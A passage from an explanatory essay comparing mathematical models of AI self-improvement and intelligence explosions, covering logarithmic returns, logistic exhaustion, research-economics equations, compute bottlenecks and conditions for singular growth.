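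The limits on accuracy and speed cap improvement, though, so they support a fixed point more than a logarithmic curve. They may also be a long way off. Perfectly weighing every possible explanation of the data would take far more computing power than anyone has, so real systems use approximations, and improving these could bring gains for a long time. Benthall acknowledged that his arguments were not decisive.

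### Returns on reinvested thinking

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) considered three possible outcomes of an AI's attempts to improve itself: an "intelligence fizzle", steady growth like that of the world economy, and an explosion that feeds on itself. The argument for a fizzle starts from the difficulty of search. For most interesting tasks in computer science, equal gains in performance require exponentially more computing power.

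In chess, for example, a player has roughly 30 legal moves in a typical position, so looking one move further ahead multiplies the number of positions by about 30. A computer that is 30 times as fast can search only one move further in the same time.

Yudkowsky supposes that an AI that invests an amount w of cognitive work gets a return of log(w). If it reinvests that return, it gets log(w + log(w)), then log(w + log(w + log(w))), and so on. With natural logarithms and w = 1,000, the first return is 6.908 and the second is 6.915. Later returns also round to 6.915, so reinvesting raises the return by only 0.1%.

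The sequence converges quickly because each step adds only the latest return to the original 1,000 units and discards the earlier ones. If past returns accumulate instead, the total grows without limit. A system that starts with 1,000 units and adds the logarithm of its total every cycle has about 9,370 after 1,000 cycles, compared with about 7,910 without reinvestment. With reinvestment, the return per cycle rises from 6.9 to 9.1, so growth speeds up slightly but is far from an explosion.

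Better algorithms can increase the returns from computing power. Chess programs save time by skipping moves that cannot affect their choice. At best, looking one move further then multiplies the computation by about 5.5 instead of about 30. Returns remain logarithmic, but each doubling of computing power adds twice as much depth as before. An AI that kept discovering methods this good would not stay on a single logarithmic curve. The fizzle argument therefore holds only if such discoveries run out or become exponentially harder to make.

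In Yudkowsky's fizzle scenario, people build an AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann, but it achieves less than he did because the easy discoveries have already been made. Millions of copies accomplish only logarithmically more than one. The copies cost more than they are worth, faster chips bring little benefit, and life goes on mostly as before for centuries.

Logarithmic returns on a single problem are not enough to produce this scenario. A million researchers working on one problem may get in each other's way, but they could instead work on a million different problems. Their total output would then grow much faster than logarithmically, unless good problems were also scarce. A small gain in performance can also be very valuable, such as when it makes an unreliable system reliable enough to use.

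Yudkowsky argued for an intelligence explosion partly from human evolution. He observed that evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. If each large gain in intelligence required exponentially more evolutionary effort, the second step should have taken much longer than the first. He called this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified".

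The comparison counts against steeply diminishing returns. The few million years since *Australopithecus* are about 0.1% of the history of life, and a logarithmic curve that began with the first organisms would barely rise in that time. But natural selection may have favoured intelligence much more strongly in our ancestors than in most earlier species, so years are a poor measure of effort. No one knows whether the two steps were equal gains, either. And evolution did not use each improvement in intelligence to redesign the brain, so the comparison provides little evidence about reinvestment.

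Yudkowsky had earlier argued in *Recursive Self-Improvement* (2008) that human-like rates of progress were very unlikely, because a process that is good at developing other processes should either flatline or explode when applied to itself. Logarithmic growth is close to the flat outcome. But he assumes that the system does most of the work of improving itself. When people keep adding researchers and chips, progress can fall between the two outcomes, as it does when total effort doubles every year.

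### Logarithmic search time

Wenyi Wang's *A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency* (2018) also reports a logarithmic relationship, but one that supports faster self-improvement. In its simulations, the time needed to find the best program grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so doubling the candidates lengthens the search by only a fixed amount. In the arguments above, by contrast, effort has to multiply for each equal gain.

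In Wang's *A Theoretical Baseline of Recursive Self-improvement*, each program in a finite set generates other programs at random, with its own fixed probabilities. A program's score is the expected number of programs the system generates, starting from that one, before it finds the best. The system switches to a new program whenever the new one has a lower score. It therefore selects programs for how well they help the search, even if they are not otherwise useful.

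Wang tested sets of 2 to about a million programs. The first program chose among the whole set with equal probability, while each of the others chose from a subset of 10 to 100. The expected number of steps rose by nearly the same amount each time the set doubled. In 100 runs with the largest set, the system always found the best program. Random guessing would need about a million attempts on average.

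Wang saw this as support for the possibility of an intelligence explosion. But the search is efficient only because the system has accurate scores, and the method for calculating them starts with the best program and works outwards until it has scored every other one. Anyone who could use this method would therefore already know the best program. Wang acknowledged that a practical system would need a score it could evaluate, and left open how well the search would work if that score were biased or noisy.

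## The view that improvement peaks and then fades

A third view expects improvement to speed up at first, because each gain makes the system better at finding the next one. It expects improvement to slow later, in a stage called optimisation exhaustion, because the search has used up most of the improvements within its reach. On this view, the rate of improvement follows a bell-shaped curve and the capability level follows an S-curve. If returns are logarithmic, by contrast, each unit of effort brings less than the one before from the start.

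### Programs that ran out of steam

Early AI researchers tried repeatedly to build programs that kept learning and improving on their own. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, wrote that these programs would "run out of steam" at a disappointingly low level. After half a century of such failures, many researchers dismissed the idea of a machine that improves itself without limit as the "bootstrap fallacy". Hall agreed that many particular programs had hit a limit, but asked whether every possible program would.

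The best-known examples are AM and its successor, EURISKO. AM, which dates from 1976, explored mathematics. It began with about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as looking at extreme cases, and a few ideas about sets. It defined prime numbers and conjectured that every whole number above 1 has exactly one prime factorisation. But its heuristics became less useful as its concepts moved further from its starting ideas. In the paper *EURISKO*, Lenat attributed AM's eventual failure to its inability to discover powerful new heuristics for the fields it had opened up.

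AM produced new concepts by making small changes to code in the programming language LISP. Because LISP is closely related to mathematics, a small change to the code for one useful mathematical concept often gave another. When Lenat applied the same kinds of change to heuristics, the results were almost always useless or worse. The success rate recovered after he developed a language for heuristics in which small changes usually made sense. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown concluded that how a program represents its ideas is crucial to forming theories. In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987) also concluded from this work that the form of a representation has to match its meaning closely.

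Exhaustion therefore depends on the method of search as well as the field. AM had exhausted the mathematics its heuristics could reach, but almost all of mathematics lay beyond them. EURISKO exhausted a much smaller field, designing fleets for the war game Traveller. As it ran out of things to try, its list of tasks for the game shrank, and after some days the program merged that list with its tasks for games in general.

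Hall also discussed a more general reason to expect improvement to run out. Every learning system needs an inductive bias, a tendency to prefer some explanations before it has seen the evidence. A strong bias speeds up learning, but it narrows what the system can learn and makes the system more likely to get stuck at a local maximum, a design that no small change would improve.

These programs show improvement fading, but they are poor evidence that it speeds up first. AM could not improve its own heuristics, so it had little of the feedback that would make improvement speed up. Yampolskiy's "Bell curve" is also poor evidence of an early speed-up, since he was writing about ordinary self-improving software.

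### Why the rate rises before it falls

A simple model can combine feedback with exhaustion. Suppose a system could reach a capability level of K at most. A more capable system searches faster, in proportion to its level A. But as it uses up the available improvements, a smaller share of its attempts succeed, and that share is 1 − A/K. Multiplying the two gives

dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K)

This is the logistic equation that Ord uses to illustrate a ceiling, in factored form.

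Multiplying out the right side gives kA − kA²/K. This rate changes by k − 2kA/K for each small unit of A, which is positive below K/2 and negative above it. The rate therefore peaks at A = K/2, where it equals kK/4. Solving the equation for a system that starts at A₀ gives the S-curve:

A(t) = K / (1 + ((K − A₀)/A₀) e^(−kt))

The table shows a system that starts at 1, with K = 100 and k = 1.

| Time | Capability level | Rate of improvement | Rate as a percentage of the level |
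|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.99 | 99% |
| 2 | 6.9 | 6.5 | 93% |
| 4 | 35.5 | 22.9 | 64% |
| 4.6 | 50 | 25 | 50% |
| 6 | 80.3 | 15.8 | 20% |
| 8 | 96.8 | 3.1 | 3% |
| 10 | 99.6 | 0.4 | 0.4% |

In the logistic model, the rate of improvement rises from about 1 to 25 and then falls, while percentage growth falls from the start. Yampolskiy asked whether an advanced system would improve faster because it is more capable, or a "newbie" would because it has more easy gains left. He noted that answering this requires deciding whether to measure improvement in absolute or percentage terms. In this model, the newbie improves fastest in percentage terms, and a system halfway to the ceiling improves fastest in absolute terms.

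The rate of improvement rises at first only because a more capable system searches faster. If search speed stayed constant, the rate would be proportional to 1 − A/K, so it would be highest at the start and then fall.

The position of the peak depends on the equation. If improvements run out faster, so that the bracket is squared, the rate peaks at a third of the ceiling. If feedback is stronger, so that the rate rises with A² instead of A and the bracket is unchanged, the peak moves to two-thirds. In that case, percentage growth also rises before it falls. A lab that saw its progress peak therefore could not conclude that it was halfway to the ceiling.

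### Burtsev's model of a hardening frontier

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, by Mikhail Burtsev of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, describes feedback and scarcity in more detail. Its capability level, x, measures how much cheaper it has become to complete a fixed set of tasks to the same standard, on a logarithmic scale. Four quantities shape the feedback:

- Recursive gain, a, is how strongly a small rise in capability would increase research productivity if nothing got in the way.
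- Operational closure, χ, is the share of this gain that reaches the successor system. Slow human review or a shortage of capacity for experiments can reduce it.
- Frontier hardening, σ, is how quickly research becomes less productive as capability rises.
- Delay, τ, is how long an improvement takes to return as higher research productivity.

The speed of progress is

dx/dt = r f(x) e^Φ

Here r is the baseline productivity of research, and f(x) shrinks as the frontier gets harder. The last factor is the boost from feedback. Φ depends on the capability the system had a time τ earlier, and it rises by χa per unit of that capability. Burtsev sets

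f(x) = (1 − x/X)^β

where X is the effective limit of the current research paradigm and β controls how quickly research gets harder on the way there. Hardening is the proportional rate at which f falls, which works out as σ = β/(X − x).

The recursive reproduction number compares the feedback with the hardening:

R = χa/σ

Without a delay, a small rise in x increases the speed of progress when R is above 1 and reduces it when R is below 1. The speed of progress in x therefore peaks when R falls past 1. The baseline r scales the feedback and the hardening equally, so it does not appear in R, and extra spending alone does not make progress self-amplifying.

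The delay τ limits how fast an advantage can grow. When R is above 1, a small lead in capability grows by a factor of less than R in each period τ. If R is 2 and the delay is six months, the lead takes more than six months to double, however much a lab spends on research.

Burtsev places today's systems at x = 0 and the limit at X = 1. He assumes that closure starts at 0.5 and approaches 1 as systems improve, following χ = 1/(1 + e^(−kx)). The reproduction number is then aχ(1 − x)/β. With a = 3, β = 2 and k = 10, it is

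- 3 × 0.5 × 1 / 2 = 0.75 at x = 0
- 3 × 0.881 × 0.8 / 2 = 1.06 at x = 0.2
- 3 × 0.993 × 0.5 / 2 = 0.74 at x = 0.5

It rises at first because more of the gains reach the successor, and falls later because the frontier becomes harder to advance. It is above 1 only between about x = 0.11 and x = 0.30, and the effect on speed is tiny. Without the delay, speed first drops by about 2.5%, almost recovers by x = 0.30, then falls again. Because speed never exceeds its starting value, a self-amplifying phase can pass without any visible peak.

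Stronger feedback changes this. Burtsev compares scenarios that all have a half-year delay and differ only in the recursive gain. He places artificial general intelligence (AGI) at x = 0.5 and artificial superintelligence (ASI) at x = 0.8. He suggests that AGI could mean broad competence across a chosen set of tasks, and ASI performs much better on the same tasks. He sets the baseline so that AGI would arrive in 2050 without feedback, broadly in line with expert surveys. The highest reproduction numbers in the table follow from his formula.

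| Scenario | Recursive gain | Highest reproduction number | Years to AGI | Years to ASI | Years from AGI to ASI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 0 | 24.00 | 96.00 | 72.00 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.35 | 74.13 | 52.79 |
| Weak supercriticality | 3 | 1.06 | 12.90 | 24.73 | 11.83 |
| Transient takeoff | 6 | 2.11 | 8.40 | 11.08 | 2.69 |
| Rapid transition | 15 | 5.29 | 4.50 | 4.95 | 0.45 |

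Feedback can matter even when it is not self-amplifying. In the smooth-scaling scenario, R stays far below 1, but ASI arrives about 22 years earlier than it would without feedback.

Only the two scenarios with the strongest feedback have a clear peak, because the average speeds implied by these dates are higher after AGI than before it. The others mostly slow down. In the rapid transition, the system covers 11% of the distance to the limit per year before AGI and 67% afterwards. With smooth scaling, it covers about 2.3% per year before AGI and 0.6% per year between AGI and ASI.

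These dates assume that computing infrastructure keeps up. If it doesn't, progress could slow long before good ideas become scarce. Burtsev examines this possibility in the weak scenario, supposing that ASI needs 100 times as much computing power as AGI and that capacity grows by about 28% a year. If capacity when AGI arrives is eight times what AGI needs, infrastructure stays ahead, but if it is only twice as much, the shortage delays ASI. On the same assumptions, the rapid transition would require initial capacity of about 90 times what AGI needs, because there would be less than half a year to build more.

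Feedback between labs could have the opposite effect. Suppose two labs each have a reproduction number of 0.7 alone and gain another 0.4 from the other's improvements. Their combined number is 1.1, so the pair is self-amplifying even though neither lab is on its own.

Burtsev says that there are no direct empirical estimates of a, β and k, and that he chose their values to illustrate different kinds of behaviour rather than to make forecasts. Small changes in these values can matter a lot. For example, reducing a from 3 to 2.8 in the weak scenario would keep R below 1 throughout.

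The eventual fade is also an assumption. Hardening grows without limit as x approaches X, so it must overtake any finite recursive gain. If σ instead stayed at 2 and a at 3, R would rise towards 1.5 and stay there. The model shows how a peak could arise, but it is not evidence that research has a frontier of this shape.

### From human speed to machine speed

In the phases that Ord describes, progress speeds up because cycles get shorter, even if each cycle brings the same percentage gain. He considers this sequence plausible:

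1. People do the research, and capability grows exponentially at human speed.
2. AI does more of the work and the generation time falls, so percentage growth rises.
3. The generation time reaches its minimum, and capability grows exponentially at machine speed.
4. Capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

For example, suppose each generation improves on the last by 10%. If the generation time falls from a year to a month, annual growth rises from 10% to 214%. With logistic growth from a level of 10 and a ceiling of one million, reaching half the ceiling would take about 121 years with yearly generations and about ten years with monthly ones.

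Percentage growth in Ord's sequence rises, stays level for a while and then falls. The absolute rate of improvement keeps rising while percentage growth is level, and peaks only as the system nears the ceiling. In the logistic table, percentage growth falls from the start because the pace of the cycles never changes.

Running out of improvements to make is one possible cause of the final slowdown. Ord also suggests that a system's growing size or complexity might make it harder to improve, which could stop its progress while much better designs were still possible.

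### New paradigms and successive curves

The most important objection to the exhaustion view is that a new paradigm can restore the supply of improvements. Burtsev allows for this by letting X move. In his weak scenario, R has fallen to 0.74 by x = 0.5. If a breakthrough then moved X from 1 to 1.5, R would jump to 1.49. Capability could follow several successive S-curves, each beginning when a discovery opens new possibilities and flattening as researchers use them up.

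Lenat thought that research fields often develop this way, with interest gradually fading between occasional bursts of discovery, many of them lucky. He therefore designed EURISKO to stay with a topic for some time, because a researcher who left every field at the first slowdown would make only superficial discoveries. The Traveller game gives a small example of a revival. After EURISKO exploited loopholes in the rules of a 1981 tournament, the organisers made changes that opened more loopholes than they closed.

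Hall used evolution to argue that improvement does not inevitably run out. Evolution also searches for improvements and builds on what it finds, so by the reasoning that applies to AM, it should have stalled at single-celled life. It did not, so he inferred that some technique keeps narrowing the search as organisms become more complex, and that programmers could probably adapt that technique to software.

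Hall found the history of science even more persuasive. At any time the dominant theories limit what scientists can see, much as a bias limits a learning program, but scientists have repeatedly replaced those theories. If a machine could match a human scientist, he reasoned, a community of such machines could do what the scientific community does. He concluded that unlimited self-improvement is possible, although the need for a community would make any takeoff slower.

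Science and evolution both show that a search can go on for a very long time, but neither shows that search speeds up when AI does it. The number of scientists has grown enormously, so continued progress does not mean that each scientist finds new ideas as easily as before. Evolution is a biased sample because nobody would exist to study it if it had stalled at single-celled life, so its success on Earth is weak evidence of how often such searches stall.

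The revivals of AM and EURISKO came largely from people rather than from the programs themselves. When AM ran out of useful heuristics, its designer supplied a better language for finding them. In the fleet game, the organisers changed the rules. EURISKO could alter the code that controlled its own search, but Lenat reported that these changes had "always resulted in bugs".

But that evidence is more than forty years old, and AI systems' abilities have changed greatly since. In 2007 Hall expected early human-level AIs to be secretaries and truck drivers rather than programmers. Ord points out that AI now helps write the code for new AI systems. This doesn't mean it can also find new paradigms, because a system can be very good at refining a design without being able to think of a different one.

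Even if progress within every paradigm follows an S-curve, the long-run curve depends on how much each new paradigm raises the ceiling on capability and how long it takes to find. If each one raises the ceiling tenfold and they arrive at equal intervals, capability grows roughly exponentially. If each raises it tenfold but takes twice as long to find as the one before, capability grows slightly faster than the cube of time. If each takes twice as long and adds only a fixed amount to the ceiling, growth is roughly logarithmic.

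### How late the peak could come

A peak in the rate of improvement is reassuring only if it comes early. In the logistic model with K = 1,000,000, k = 1 and a start at 1, the rate climbs from about 1 to 250,000 before it falls, and half of the total gain is still to come when it peaks. In Burtsev's rapid transition, R stays at or above 1 until about x = 0.87, which is after ASI.

Yampolskiy, like Hutter, thought the limits of intelligence might be too far away to matter in practice. A slowdown after a late peak would not reverse the earlier changes.

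Early growth looks almost exponential, so it gives little warning of a peak. Burtsev proposes measuring whether each gain in research capability is becoming more effective at producing the next. He thinks a change in this measure might be detectable before the most visible acceleration.

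## The view that feedback can outrun diminishing returns

People who expect continued acceleration usually accept that improvements get harder to find. But in AI research, each improvement can also enlarge the workforce that looks for the next one. If the workforce grows faster than the difficulty, progress speeds up even though every step takes more work than the last.

In the research group Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson imagine AI systems that can do every task in AI research and run on a fixed set of chips. One copy writes one research paper a month, and the first two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two copies. The time until efficiency doubles again depends on how many papers the second doubling takes.

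| Papers needed for each doubling | Months each doubling takes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 6, 18, 54 | 2, 3, 4.5, 6.75 | Progress slows |
| 2, 4, 8, 16 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | Growth stays exponential |
| 2, 3, 4.5, 6.75 | 2, 1.5, 1.1, 0.8 | Progress accelerates, with infinitely many doublings in 8 months |

Returns diminish in all three rows. Progress accelerates only in the last, because each doubling of the workforce more than covers the extra papers.

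Solomonoff assumed that every doubling of chip speed takes the same amount of thinking, so his researchers need two years for the first doubling but, thinking twice as fast, only one year for the second. If each doubling took twice as much thinking as the last, they would still need two years every time. Ord notes that keeping chips improving exponentially has in fact required more and more labour and capital.

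### The research-economics model

Economists have a standard equation for this contest between effort and difficulty. Charles Jones introduced it in 1995 to explain economic growth:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

In the AI version, A measures how efficiently software uses computing power, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for the productivity of each researcher. The other two parameters represent different kinds of diminishing returns:

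- λ is at most 1 and represents duplicated effort. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 41% faster, because some of them repeat each other's work.
- β is above 0 and represents ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.4 and the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of A cuts the percentage growth rate by 24%.

With a fixed number of researchers, growth is therefore always slower than exponential. Jones suggested that technology had kept growing exponentially because the population did.

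AI can supply the growing population itself. If AI does all the research, the amount of labour is the computing power devoted to it, C, multiplied by the software's efficiency:

L = CA

Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^λ A^(1−β) = k A^p

where k = δC^λ and the growth exponent is p = 1 + λ − β. If C is fixed, k is a constant, and growth is faster than exponential when p is above 1. This happens exactly when λ is greater than β.

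The same condition can be written with the returns ratio r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Suppose L and A both grow at steady percentage rates. Jones's equation allows this only if L^λ grows as fast as A^β, so each doubling of L comes with λ/β doublings of A. Cumulative research eventually grows at the same rate as L, which gives

r = λ/β

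Therefore p is above 1 exactly when r is above 1. The two numbers are still different, since p = 1 + β(r − 1). Papers do not always use the same letters, and Ord, for example, writes r for the exponent.

The next table shows three systems that start at A = 1 with k = 1 per year.

| λ | β | r | p | After 1 year | After 2 | After 4 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 2.3 | 4.3 | 10.9 | 56 |
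| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 54.6 | 22,026 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 3.1 | 12.9 | 3,125 | diverges at year 5 |

When p is not 1, the solution is

A(t) = (1 − (p − 1)t)^(−1/(p−1))

With p = 1.2, the bracket is 1 − 0.2t, which reaches zero at year 5, so A passes every finite level before then. With p = 0.6, the solution is (1 + 0.4t)^2.5, which never levels off and reaches about 10,800 after a century. After one year, the fastest of the three systems is only about a third ahead of the slowest.

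Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects A to become infinite. Supporters of the model claim only that it could fit well over a large range of capabilities before other factors dominate.

Even below the threshold, progress can be fast for a while. In one of Forethought's examples, the first doubling of software takes a month and r is 0.7. If research effort is never duplicated, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software still improves about 30-fold in just under a year. If r is 3 instead, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last, and infinitely many doublings fit into three months. In the first year, therefore, being just above the threshold matters less than the size of the initial speed-up.

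### Why the feedback might be strong enough

Part of Forethought's case concerns how large the AI workforce would be when AI can first do all the research. Training a leading model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. In 2025, the chips that trained such a model could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies, and Eth and Davidson expected this to rise to many millions within a few years. They acknowledged that the first fully capable systems might think slowly. If the AI takes thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies do the work of only a few thousand experts. Efficiency gains would then enlarge that workforce.

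The rest of the case is that r may be above 1 and could stay there for some time. Eth and Davidson's rough estimate for fixed hardware is 0.5 to 2, so r could also be below 1. They accept that r must eventually fall to zero, because software on a given set of chips cannot improve forever. But they see no reason for the limit to lie just above human ability, since being the first species on Earth able to do science does not make humans the most capable species possible. They also expect the first systems that automate AI research to need far more computation in training than a human brain uses while growing up, which should leave plenty of room for more efficient learning.

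This is a good argument that software is not close to its limit, but r could drop below 1 long before software reaches that limit. A follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, therefore models both the initial speed-up and the distance to the effective limits of software.

Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* identifies the central issue as the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much better a system gets at thinking when it uses its thinking to improve itself. His argument does not depend on an estimate of r. Chips improved exponentially for decades while the brains of the people designing them stayed much the same. If the designers ran on those chips, Yudkowsky thought it would be strange for the next improvement to take as many months as before. He compared expecting the same pace to a mistake the economist Robert Lucas had criticised,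 assuming that a statistical relationship will survive a change in the system that produced it.

He was right that the old schedule would be a poor guide. But faster designers would not speed up curing concrete or etching wafers, so the overall speed-up depends on how much of the schedule consists of thinking. The argument is stronger for software, which requires less physical construction.

Software is also only one of the feedback loops. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes it from loops in which AI improves chip technology and chip production. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) analyses how such loops combine. Progress in one research sector can help others, and higher economic output can pay for more research. In that paper's model, growth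 becomes explosive if the combined feedback overcomes diminishing returns, even if no single loop does so alone.

They also ran a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. Full automation of software research, with only 5% automation in other sectors, led to a singularity within six years. This result depends on the assumed links between sectors still holding as growth accelerates. Feedback is common, and explosive growth requires it to be unusually strong. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that better chips already power the tools engineers use to design chips.

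### More AI workers and better ones

Substituting L = CA treats having more AI researchers as equivalent to having better ones. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that this implies enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He replaces the single pool of labour with many research tasks. AI can do some of these tasks, only people can do others, and extra work on one task is a poor substitute for missing work on another.

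In this model, capability has a narrower meaning than elsewhere. It is α, the share of research tasks that AI can perform. Efficiency is how much AI gets done on those tasks per unit of computing power. If efficiency became unlimited while α stayed fixed, research output would approach a ceiling of

L(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

where L now counts only human researchers and σ, between 0 and 1, measures how easily one task can substitute for another. With Tadepalli's value of 0.61, unlimited AI labour on half the tasks would multiply research output by only about six. On 90% of tasks the figure is about 370, and on 99% it is about 134,000. The last few tasks matter a great deal because people can concentrate on whatever AI cannot do.

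Extending AI to more tasks without making it more efficient also fails, because the same computing power is spread more thinly. Tadepalli therefore finds two conditions for lasting acceleration, and both must hold:

- λη/β > 1
- λμ/((1 − σ)β) > 1

When the general level of AI technology rises by 1%, efficiency rises by η% and the share of human-only tasks falls by μ%. If η is 1, the first condition is the earlier rule that r must exceed 1. The second condition is new. Meeting one condition by a wide margin does not make up for failing the other.

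The conditions do not require AI to take over all research. The human share never has to reach zero, as long as it keeps shrinking fast enough. This answers the objection that a single task reserved for people must stop an explosion, but it also means that we cannot assume cheaper AI workers are sufficient. In Tadepalli's simulations, an explosion occurs in 49% of cases, and efficiency is the obstacle more often than capability.

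The economist Benjamin Jones (2025) also models research as a set of tasks. He finds that the speed-up from AI depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are. His model applies to any field of research, including cancer treatment, where many of the bottlenecks are physical.

Ord makes a related criticism of the substitution L = CA. Because A measures efficiency, he calls the result a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent. Tadepalli's result does not contradict this, because Ord is discussing a case where AI already does all the work.

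### The compute bottleneck

Tadepalli's model covers only the computing power that runs AI workers. AI research also needs a lot of computing power for experiments, and this need is the most serious objection to an explosion driven by software alone. In the past, software improved while researchers had more and more chips to test ideas on. If much of that progress came from the added chips, the historical record makes research labour look more productive than it would be on fixed hardware.

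Growing hardware may also have kept easy improvements available, because each new scale of computing let researchers try methods that had never worked before. With hardware fixed, they would have to keep searching at a scale that others had already explored, so Forethought accepts that returns might diminish more steeply than in the past.

In a simple extension of the model, research needs thinking and experiments in equal measure, so research input is the square root of the product of L and the number of experiments. If the number of experiments stays fixed, research input rises only with the square root of A. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, the values that produced divergence at year 5, the exponent p then falls from 1.2 to 0.9 and r from 1.5 to 0.75, so there is no explosion.

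The main reply is that better software lets the same chips run more useful experiments. If doubling efficiency allows twice as many, experiments grow as fast as AI labour and p returns to 1.2. In this example, growth is still faster than exponential as long as each doubling allows at least 27% more useful experiments.

Whether efficiency gains let researchers run many more experiments depends on how large a useful experiment has to be. If researchers can test ideas on small models, the number of experiments can rise quickly. If they must test them at close to the latest system's full scale, most of the savings disappear, because developers usually put efficiency gains into making that system more powerful.

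Eth and Davidson cite GPT-4 as evidence that small experiments can be useful. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth as much computing power. But predicting how one method will perform at a larger scale is easier than choosing among new methods, some of which may work only at that scale.

Their other replies are about using computing power better. Abundant AI labour could find bugs before an experiment starts, choose more informative tests and stop each one as soon as the result is clear. Research could also shift towards prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning, which need less computation, or towards a new approach to AI that needs little or no training. These workarounds are plausible, but they can keep research going and still leave r below 1. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* adds that a shortage of training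 data could also slow software progress.

Another bottleneck is the number of researchers who can work at once. Jones's equation assumes that doubling research labour speeds progress by the same proportion however many researchers there already are. If λ is 0.5, a million times as many researchers would make progress a thousand times as fast. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls this extrapolation implausible, because researchers must be able to divide the work into useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results. The paper still predicts that automated research will probably produce an explosion. One way round the problem is to run each AI faster instead of running more copies, since a faster researcher can do the steps in order.

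The time needed to train each new system is harder to avoid. Training the most powerful models can take months, and even thousands of researchers must wait for training to finish before they can use a model. Eth and Davidson reply that developers could use some of the efficiency gains to shorten training. If training became 30 times as efficient, a two-month run could take a third as long and still leave a tenfold gain for making the system more powerful. Repeating this could bring training times towards zero. How far they can fall matters more than the equation for A suggests.

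### Growth that is faster than exponential but never singular

In the equation dA/dt = kA^p, growth that is faster than exponential is always singular. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of using a power of A. For a general rule dA/dt = f(A), with f positive, the time needed to pass every finite level is

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from the starting level to infinity

The formula adds up the time that each small gain takes. With f(A) = A^1.2 and a start at 1, the total is 5 years, as before. With f(A) = A log A, the total is infinite, so A never becomes infinite in a finite time, but it still grows extremely fast. A system that starts at 2 reaches 1.1 million after three units of time and a number with 45 digits after five.

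Growth could be faster than exponential without becoming singular if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the number of researchers grew, perhaps because they could use one another's discoveries. Ord thinks the range of conditions for such growth is narrow, since even mild duplication of work or rising difficulty would slow growth to exponential or below. This range becomes much wider when improvement comes in separate cycles.

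The equation dA/dt = A² shows why. A system that starts at 1 diverges after one unit of time, because every tiny gain immediately contributes to the next. The corresponding step rule is

A(n+1) = A(n) + A(n)²

If each cycle takes one unit of time, the system has reached only 2 by the date on which the smooth version diverges. Over the next four cycles it reaches 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. This growth is faster than exponential, but it cannot reach infinity in finite time while the cycle length is fixed, because only finitely many cycles finish before any given date and each adds a finite amount.

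Singular growth therefore requires the cycles themselves to get shorter. Ord's Singularity Theorem gives the exact condition. Let T(n) be the generation time of cycle n and ΔA(n) the gain it brings. If all the gains are positive, growth is singular if and only if both of these hold:

- The sum of all the generation times T(n) is finite.
- The sum of all the gains ΔA(n) is infinite.

The two conditions are together sufficient for singular growth because infinitely many cycles then finish by a finite date, and their gains raise A above every finite level before that date. Each condition is also necessary. If the generation times have an infinite sum, only finitely many cycles finish before any given date. If the gains have a finite sum, A never exceeds a fixed level.

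Solomonoff's example meets both conditions, since its intervals add up to four years. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, later found that the intervals need not shrink this quickly for their total to be finite. If the nth generation of machines is n² times as fast as the first, and the first interval is two years, the intervals add up to about 3.3 years. If the nth generation is only n times as fast, the total is infinite.

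The harmonic rule, under which cycle n adds 1/n to A, can also meet both conditions. Suppose the first cycle takes a year and each later cycle takes half as long as the one before. The cycle times add up to two years and the gains add up to infinity, so A passes every finite level within two years, even though each cycle adds less than the last.

But almost all the growth would have to happen in the last day of the two years. Under the harmonic rule from the earlier example, a system that starts at 1 is at 3.9 after ten cycles, when less than a day remains. If no cycle can take less than one day, the system stops accelerating in the tenth cycle and then completes one cycle a day. After a century it has reached only about 12.

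If every generation takes at least some minimum time, growth cannot become infinite in a finite time, because that would require infinitely many generations. Ord expects training times to reach a minimum that further software improvements cannot lower.

A second example from Ord shows that growth can be extremely fast without a singularity. Suppose cycle n takes 1/n years and each cycle multiplies A by 2^A. The cycle times shrink towards zero, but their sum is infinite, so A never becomes infinite in finite time. Yet if A starts at 1, it grows to 2, 8, 2,048 and then a number with 620 digits in just over two years. Real systems would run into physical limits long before that. The important questions for safety are how much progress happens each year and how long it lasts, and ruling out a singularity does not settle either.

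### Comparing the conditions

*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* states its conditions for the continuous form. If, above some capability level, the rate of improvement is at least aA^p, with a positive and p above 1, then A diverges in finite time. For a system that starts above that level, the wait is at most

A(0)^(1−p) / (a(p − 1))

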